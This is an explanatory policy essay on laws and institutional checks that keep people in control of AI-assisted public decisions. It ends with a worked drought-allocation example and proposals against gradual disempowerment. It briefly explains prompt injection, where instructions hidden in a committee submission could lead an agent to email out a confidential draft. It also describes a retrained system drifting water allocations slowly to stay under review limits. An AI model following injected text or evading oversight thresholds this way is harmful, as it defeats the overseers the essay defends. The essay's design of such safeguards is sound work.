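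Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Arkansas nurses would not have met these requirements, because they could not change the hours of care that the software set.

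Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally allows a system to act by itself as long as a person "on the loop" can intervene. The main exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control. Article 14 therefore falls short of the claim, made in a commentary in The European Files, that human oversight ensures that AI tools complement human judgement and do not replace it.

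National authorities can fine companies that break these rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to allow fines on public bodies. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists people's rights to complain and to ask for an explanation among the law's main features. The right to an explanation does not cover critical infrastructure, so a family whose electricity was cut off on the advice of an AI system could not use it to find out why.

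### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. In June, the European Parliament approved a postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for infrastructure and elections, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The final law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

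The delay was meant to have standards and guidance ready before companies needed them, as SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) explains. That is reasonable, since a developer cannot easily design for "effective" oversight before anyone has settled what it involves. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the political groups disagreed about the change. Three groups wanted more simplification, while the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

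France will elect a president in 2027 before any of these duties apply. The delay may affect older systems for longer, because the 2024 text exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a privately owned waterworks that installs an AI safety system before the duties begin could run it for years without having to meet Article 14.

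### Decisions based "solely" on software

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to reserving decisions to people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or striking her off a voter register would normally count. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

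Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not govern whether AI may draft a tax bill or adjust a power station. Its weakest point is the word "solely". If a person makes the decision after considering the software's advice, the article rightly does not apply. But an organisation might try to get the same exemption by having someone click "approve" on every case. European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that this does not work, because the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

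In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whom a bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She had asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court handling her case noted that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

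The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to hold to account, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have made no decision that she could challenge.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the software influenced a decision, as well as on who signed it. In the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, a model chose which claims officials examined. Before the ruling, a government could have argued fairly confidently that the officials' involvement took such a case outside Article 22. Now it would have to show that they did not rely too heavily on the model. But the court did not say how strongly a decision must draw on software for the article to apply, so an agency that follows its software in 80% of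 cases cannot be sure whether it is covered.

National courts have also examined whether the people who sign off on decisions actually make them. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. Members of the European Parliament's employment committee later asked for a separate law under which nobody could be hired or fired solely on an algorithm's decision, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*. Such a law would still need to define "solely", because a person's part in a decision can be merely symbolic.

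The exceptions to Article 22 could widen. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. SCL reported in March 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering the proposed changes to data protection law.

### A treaty and two resolutions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. According to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it covers public authorities and private organisations acting on their behalf. States must also address the risks from other private companies, but can choose how. Digital Watch reports that states have this flexibility partly because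 64 countries with very different views had to agree on the text. They settled on general principles such as human dignity and transparency, with minimal obligations for companies.

The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, but signing alone does not bind them to the treaty's obligations. The treaty cannot enter into force until five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In March 2026, the European Parliament agreed to the EU's ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) called the vote an important step in the EU's internal procedure. Three months later, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly was still urging states to ratify the treaty so that it could take effect.

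Resolution 2662 of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), makes that appeal. The Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, warns that giving AI more responsibility for decisions could lower "human cognitive standards" and narrow the range of perspectives. It wants accessible redress for victims and asks governments to consider a moratorium on "super" AI that would surpass human abilities. But the resolution does not name any decision that a person must make. It also encourages large AI-powered consultations, which, as the British example showed, can give software considerable influence over what officials think the public wants.

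On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. In it, Parliament states that AI may help with evidence and with simplifying or evaluating laws, but must never replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). The rapporteur's draft in March did not include this principle and asked only that the institutions' use of AI remain human-centred. TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* describes the resolution as non-binding.

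Even if the resolution were law, a minister could easily satisfy it by reading out a decision that her software had written. She would then have taken political responsibility for the decision, and it would not be purely automated. The resolution may have more effect through a proposed "AI observatory", a small unit that would help parliamentary committees assess how AI affects democratic processes. Its staff could at least find out how such decisions are made.

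### Britain and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but loosened it in 2025. Organisations there may now make most decisions about people entirely by software, as long as those affected can contest them and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The 2025 law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it more explicit than the EU's text that a decision is still solely automated if a person merely clicks to approve it.

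In September 2026, a committee of both houses of the British parliament called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. Placing more of that liability on developers would make it harder to blame whoever gave the final approval. The government had two months to respond, but does not have to accept any of the recommendations.

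The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act or Article 22. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use "high-impact" AI, which includes AI in the safety-critical functions of power grids. Agencies can waive these requirements in particular cases, and a later administration can withdraw the policy without a vote in Congress.

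Some states have gone further on specific subjects. Since 2025, California has allowed only licensed health professionals to deny insurance coverage on the grounds that a treatment is not medically necessary, though insurers may still use AI to process claims. Such state laws may face more resistance because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

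### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the narrowest one reserved to people, and reserving it has the broadest support. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other abides by it.

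A month later, Congress included a related provision in the annual defence authorisation act. The provision makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, a person must act before a weapon is launched. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have banned spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

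This rule is fairly easy to agree on because the decision is rare and easy to identify. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so keeping people in charge barely reduces efficiency. Each government also has a strong interest in the other's restraint. The rule becomes harder to apply as the reserved decision becomes more common. In a 2021 text quoted by Janes, members of the European Parliament wanted a human to make every decision to select a target and attack it with an autonomous weapon. An army might face thousands of such decisions in a week, and its enemy could gain an advantage by making them faster.

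Reserving the launch decision to a person does not by itself protect the information that person relies on. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed them. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov's reasons for doubting the system came from outside it. A president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI-written summary of the warning data might have no independent reason to doubt that summary.

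The European Parliament's November resolution also calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. This precedent is more demanding than the Biden–Xi statement because the non-proliferation regime relies on inspectors, who can count centrifuges and weigh uranium. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that an official had thought about a decision before approving it.

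### A signature without control

Green argues that human oversight policies shift blame onto reviewers who cannot reliably catch errors. This criticism applies to most of the texts described here, including the non-binding ones.

The better laws specify some of what human reviewers need. Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems that reviewers can understand and stop, and Article 26 requires employers to give reviewers training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. A regulator could add both requirements but would still have trouble telling careful reviewers from careless ones.

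Suppose a benefits agency's software is wrong in 1% of cases. A reviewer who caught every error would still agree with it 99% of the time, so a high rate of agreement proves little. If an inspector found that she had approved 300 decisions in a row, that would be more suspicious, because the chance that all 300 were correct is only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

If the software were wrong once in 1,000 cases, the inspector would need to see about 3,000 approvals in a row for equally strong evidence. Planting known errors among the cases would be quicker. It would also test the agency rather than the individual, because most staff would probably fail if the agency gave them a minute per case.

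The legal requirement is still useful. Someone who has been wrongly refused a benefit has a stronger case if the law required a real human decision and the agency cannot show that anyone made one. Without such a rule, the agency could admit that nobody had looked at the claim and still be within the law. The SCHUFA ruling helps a person in this position in the same way.

### Reserving decisions that people make badly

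The opposite objection is that these laws might work as intended and make people worse off. Scanners count ballots more accurately on average than people do, and the operators at Three Mile Island would have done better to leave the automatic cooling alone. A law that required a human to approve every emergency shutdown of a reactor would be dangerous. If software someday decides asylum or benefit claims more accurately than officials, more people will be wrongly refused if the law reserves those decisions to officials.

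This objection is strong where a decision has a correct answer that someone can check later, but much weaker for political decisions. No test can show that a program is more accurate than a parliament at choosing between a hospital and a school, because the right choice depends partly on what people want and whom they are willing to disappoint. The argument for reserving that choice to people is that voters can remove those who made it. For a reactor, the corresponding human decision is where to set the limits that trigger a shutdown, and engineers and regulators can take months to make it.

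Since 2017, German administrative law has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. An authority can meet the second condition when it charges a fixed fee, for example, but not when it decides on a permit that requires officials to weigh jobs against river pollution. This restriction wouldn't prevent every failure, since Australia's Robodebt rule involved no judgement and was still unlawful.

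A law can also reserve only one of the possible outcomes to people, as California does for medical refusals. The permit officer with 400 drafts a day had 72 seconds for each. If software could grant the 85% of applications that were straightforward, she would have eight minutes for each of the other 60. Applicants with good cases would get a quick answer, and only a person could refuse an application.

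For discharge permits, however, this arrangement should be reversed. If a metal-plating workshop is wrongly refused a permit, it loses some time and money, and it can appeal. A wrongly granted permit puts metals in the river, and the people downstream may not know there was a decision to challenge. The legislature would do better to let software handle routine refusals, subject to appeal, and let only the officer grant permits.

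## Institutional checks that let people take a decision back

An agency can take a decision back from an AI system only if it has someone who notices when the system goes wrong, someone with the power to stop it, and another way of doing the work. Whether it has these depends mostly on its staff, budget and contracts. Even if the law lets only an officer decide on river permits, she can't take those decisions back if her office can no longer assess applications without the software.

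Checks that let people take a decision back are easiest to arrange before an AI system starts operating. At that point an agency can still decide against the system, which would leave it nothing to reverse later. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders plan how to introduce an AI system before asking whether to use one at all.

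The parliamentary officials who met under the IPU in May 2026 gave similar advice about AI agents. Before a parliament deploys an agent, they want it to decide who will supervise the agent, how, and at which points in the work. It should also redesign the process first, since an agent tends to amplify existing weaknesses. The officials recommended requiring human approval at critical points, making oversight independent of the agent, and isolating the agent so that its errors cannot spread. One danger they had in mind is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a committee submission. Denying the agent access to email would stop it from following such instructions to email out a confidential draft, whereas a written policy would not.

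An agency can combine several checks, each of which deals with a different failure.

| Check | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate that expires | A trial becomes permanent by default | Repeated evaluations and votes | Legislators renew it without good evidence |
| Tested manual fallback | Switching the system off would stop the service | Spare staff and equipment | The plan exists only on paper |
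| Practice without the system | Staff forget how to do the work | Slower work on practice days | Managers cancel practice when they are busy |
| Independent checking | Reviewers accept the system's errors | Some work done twice | The checker relies on the same data or model |
| Records open to outsiders | The agency misses or hides a pattern of errors | Staff time and protection of privacy | The records are incomplete, or nobody reads them |
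| Appeal to a person who can overturn | Someone suffers from a wrong decision | Trained staff and some delay | Few people appeal, or the error continues in other cases |
| Contract that allows a change of supplier | The supplier withdraws or changes the system | A higher price and tests of alternatives | The new supplier uses the same model |

### Mandates that expire

A system with an expiry date stops if nobody acts, so its supporters have to make their case again to keep it. Otherwise, it continues until someone finds the time and votes to remove it.

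France's experience with AI video surveillance shows how institutional checks can go wrong. A law of May 2023 allowed software to scan camera footage of large events for signs of trouble such as abandoned objects and crowd movements. The software alerts a human operator, who alone decides what to do, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). The government presented the scheme as an experiment for the 2024 Paris Olympics, due to end in March 2025.

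Parliament tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted. Parliament then extended the trial to 2027, this time citing the 2030 Winter Olympics, and in August 2026 extended it again to the end of 2030. The latest law also covers buildings and public places at particular risk (La Quadrature du Net, *Loi RIPOST adoptée*, 2026). Permission to monitor such a place can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists.

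The evaluations did not settle whether the software was useful. A review by the French Sénat found the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it, although the Paris police and the other users all praised it. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a deputy quoted an evaluation that called the results for crowd movements "still uncertain". Legislators can reasonably extend a trial because its results are inconclusive, so they could keep extending this one indefinitely.

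To prevent this, a legislature could decide in advance what result would justify renewal, and let the mandate lapse if the evaluation does not show it. It could also require a separate vote on any wider use. The French expiry dates did make the government return to parliament for an extension, which the Constitutional Council struck out, but they did not require anyone to show that the software worked.

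### A fallback that people have practised

England reversed a large automated decision within four days in August 2020. Schools had closed because of the pandemic, so the exam regulator used a statistical formula instead of exams to set grades for school leavers. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. After protests, the government gave students their teachers' grades unless the formula had given a higher one. It could do this quickly because every school had already submitted a full set of grades. But universities had already begun to fill their places, so the reversal came too late for some students to get the place they wanted.

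People need a way to operate physical equipment by hand when they lose control of the software that runs it. In December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. A company without enough crews, or with switches that only worked through software, would have taken much longer.

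A sudden return to manual control can itself be dangerous. Stein cites Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected in 2009 after ice affected the speed sensors. The crew did not respond with the manual recovery the situation required, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. Stein cautions that automation bias was not the only problem. The accident suggests that a fallback should begin with a simple, safe action that gives people time to understand what has happened.

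Asking staff what they would do is a poor test of a fallback. In research that Stein describes, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Stein recommends doing selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule. This requires an office to keep the underlying data, older software and written procedures, which it might otherwise discard to save money.

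The French town of Aulnay-sous-Bois shows that people can take work back soon after automating it. The town tested AI video surveillance from 2021 to 2023, then had to stop because a new law did not include it in the national trial. According to Boursorama's *Vidéosurveillance et IA, sujet de discorde politique à Aulnay-Sous-Bois*, 23 staff now watch the town's 550 cameras in shifts around the clock. They cannot see everything, and the mayor wants the software back as soon as the law allows. The head of the municipal police thinks that in ten years there may be no people watching the cameras. If he is right, a later mayor who wanted to switch the software off would first have to recruit and train a new team.

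### Independent checks and open records

Stein proposes that reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's answer, but only on conclusions that matter for safety, where a missed error would be serious enough to justify the extra work. Stein also wants organisations to track how often staff accept the AI's advice, how thoroughly they check it and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If reviewers caught 80% of planted errors in January and 50% in June, managers would know that review was getting worse before a serious mistake got through. There is no direct evidence yet of how well these proposals work in nuclear regulation.

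Using a different AI model to check a decision costs less than using a person, but the model may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model is more useful if it gets its information from another source or has a different task, such as looking only for reasons to reject a proposal. A few lines of ordinary code can catch some errors, such as a water plan that allocates more water than the reservoir holds.

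Outsiders can look for patterns that an agency has missed or would prefer to ignore. They need the information the system received, its output, the version of the model, and the name of the person who approved the result. They also need evidence that the software did not produce, such as the paper ballots used in a risk-limiting audit. Britain's experience shows that departments may not comply with a duty to publish. The government said in early 2024 that its departments would have to publish records of the algorithms they used, but The Guardian reported in November that no department had registered a system since the announcement.

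### Appeals and changes of supplier

An appeal only works if the person who hears it can overturn the decision and does not depend on the same software. It should also have consequences beyond the individual case. The Australian tribunal that rejected a Robodebt calculation in 2017 could help the person who appealed, but the scheme continued for two more years. An agency could commit in advance to suspend a system and recheck its past decisions after a set number of appeals succeed on the same ground.

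Regulators and courts can also stop a system without waiting for an individual appeal. In April 2023 the French data protection authority inspected software in Nice that detected illegally parked cars outside schools and alerted the police. It issued a formal notice in November 2024 and found the system unlawful about six months later. The city challenged the finding and lost in January 2026. France's highest administrative court ruled that permission to use cameras did not include permission to analyse their images automatically, as Clubic's *Le Conseil d'État vient de tracer une ligne rouge* (2026) reports. The check worked, but the 33 months from inspection to judgment would be far too slow for a decision about a harvest or a hospital's water.

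An agency can also lose control of a decision if a supplier withdraws its model. Officials at the IPU meeting thought complete independence from suppliers was unrealistic for most parliaments. They recommended that parliaments record which suppliers and countries they depend on, plan for a loss of access, and make it possible to move the work to another system. A contract can help by requiring the supplier to give the agency its data and logs in a usable format and to give notice before changing the model. The agency should then run the alternative system occasionally to check that it works.

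### A drought, worked through

Suppose a regional authority wants an AI system to allocate water in a drought. One reservoir supplies 400,000 people, 900 farms and several factories, and the system would update the plan every day. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

The elected regional council sets the goals by public vote before the dry season. It chooses a minimum supply for households, a minimum flow for the river and a share for each farm. The AI system can read these numbers but cannot edit them.

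| Decision | Who or what makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Change a farm's supply by up to 3% of the share the council set | AI system | An engineer can veto the change |
| Change it by more than 3% | Duty engineer | She gives reasons and a day's notice |
| Go below the household or river minimum | Regional council | An engineer may act first for 24 hours in an emergency |
| Close valves after a burst pipe | Conventional controller | It follows fixed limits that the AI cannot change |

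The engineers take back control if the reservoir sensors differ from a daily hand reading by more than ten centimetres, or if the system's forecasts miss by more than 5% for three days in a row. They also take over if ten appeals succeed on the same ground, or if they catch fewer than 80% of the errors planted to test them, because the system should not act alone when nobody is checking it properly. Any duty engineer can switch the system off immediately and give the reason the next day. Switching it back on requires two signatures and a written reason. These rules make it easier to stop the software than to agree with it, which is usually the easier choice.

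Without the AI, the authority uses a printed rota that gives each farm fixed hours of water. The rota is wasteful, but everybody knows it and staff can begin using it within an hour. To stay in practice, the engineers plan the allocation by hand on one day in every 14. If they use 5% more water on those days, the cost over the season is

$$\frac{5\%}{14} \approx 0.4\%$$

A farmer can appeal to a water officer, who must answer within 48 hours and can restore the supply. The officer has a small reserve of water for appeals, so helping one farm does not mean cutting off another. The authority publishes each day's plan and the reasons for large changes. Its contract lets it take its data to another supplier.

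The mandate ends on 31 October, when the dry season is over and changing methods is least risky. If the council does not vote to renew it, the authority returns to the rota. The council has agreed to renew only if an outside auditor finds that the system saved at least 3% of the water without breaching either minimum.

### Three tests of the design

A fast emergency would leave no time for the council to vote. If a main burst at three in the morning and drained 50 cubic metres a minute from a 2,000-cubic-metre tank that supplies a hospital, the tank would be empty in 40 minutes. The conventional controller would close the damaged section at once, and the duty engineer would use her emergency powers to reroute water to the hospital. If she lived an hour away, though, she would arrive too late to use them. The AI would also base its next plan on a map of the network that still showed the broken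 main as working, so a burst should suspend the AI until an engineer has updated the map.

A slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose the supplier retrains the system to reduce economic losses, and it begins to move water from small farms to large exporters. It cuts the small farms' supply by 0.5% a week. If the authority compared each plan with the previous week's, no change would ever reach the 3% limit, and after 26 weeks the small farms would have lost

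$$1 - 0.995^{26} \approx 12\%$$

This design measures the limit against the share that the council set, so the system needs an engineer's approval in the seventh week. Even if she approved the cut out of habit, farmers could see the pattern in the published plans, and the council would have to review the results before renewing the mandate. A drift of less than 3% could go unnoticed all season, but it would do limited harm.

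The design is weakest against a government that does not want to be checked. A council majority could appoint a friendly auditor, leave the appeals post vacant and renew the mandate whatever the evidence. Rules from a higher level of government would help, as they did in Nice, where a national regulator and court overruled the city. But the French parliament authorised and extended AI surveillance by changing the law. The Constitutional Council could delay an extension because of how parliament had passed it, but parliament only had to put the extension in another bill. Farmers could see from published records that the council was favouring its friends, but they would still need a court, a newspaper or an election to do anything about it. In a country without these, the government can remove technical and administrative checks whenever it chooses.

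### Remedies for gradual disempowerment

Even if every agency had good checks, society as a whole could still become too dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose society-wide remedies, starting with measuring how much influence people still have. Governments could record the share of economic output that AI produces, separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. In politics, they could track the complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts, policy and the security forces, and how much elections and other democratic processes still affect outcomes. These measures would be hard to interpret. Laws can become more complex without AI, for example, and nobody knows at what level the loss of influence becomes difficult to reverse.

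Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting AI's influence directly. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict how far AI may own assets and take part in markets. Taxes on AI revenue could pay for keeping people involved in important sectors. But they warn that such limits will probably "serve mostly as stopgaps", because a limit usually means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more people gain by evading the limit. A company may delegate decisions to AI even if the law forbids it. A country that limits AI may also fall behind countries that don't, so the limits would need international coordination.

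There was a small example of such evasion at the IPU meeting. Several parliaments reported that banning unapproved AI tools worked less well than offering staff approved ones, because people used whatever was available. One parliament built tested connections that unapproved tools could use, which at least brought those tools into an environment it controlled.

Because of this weakness, Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen people's influence as well as limit AI's. They suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They doubt that more direct democracy would be enough. The delegates would bring back the problems of shared errors and outdated views discussed earlier.

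Kulveit and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is a research programme rather than a policy. It would study how to align whole systems, so that an economy or a state made up of people and many AI systems keeps serving human interests. They say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they believe it is still possible to intervene.

The warning about stopgaps applies more to some checks than to others. A regional water authority faces less pressure to cut corners than a trading firm because no competitor can take its customers. If the incentive to evade a limit also grows with the benefits lost under it, practice days that add about 0.4% to the season's water use should last longer than a ban on the whole system.
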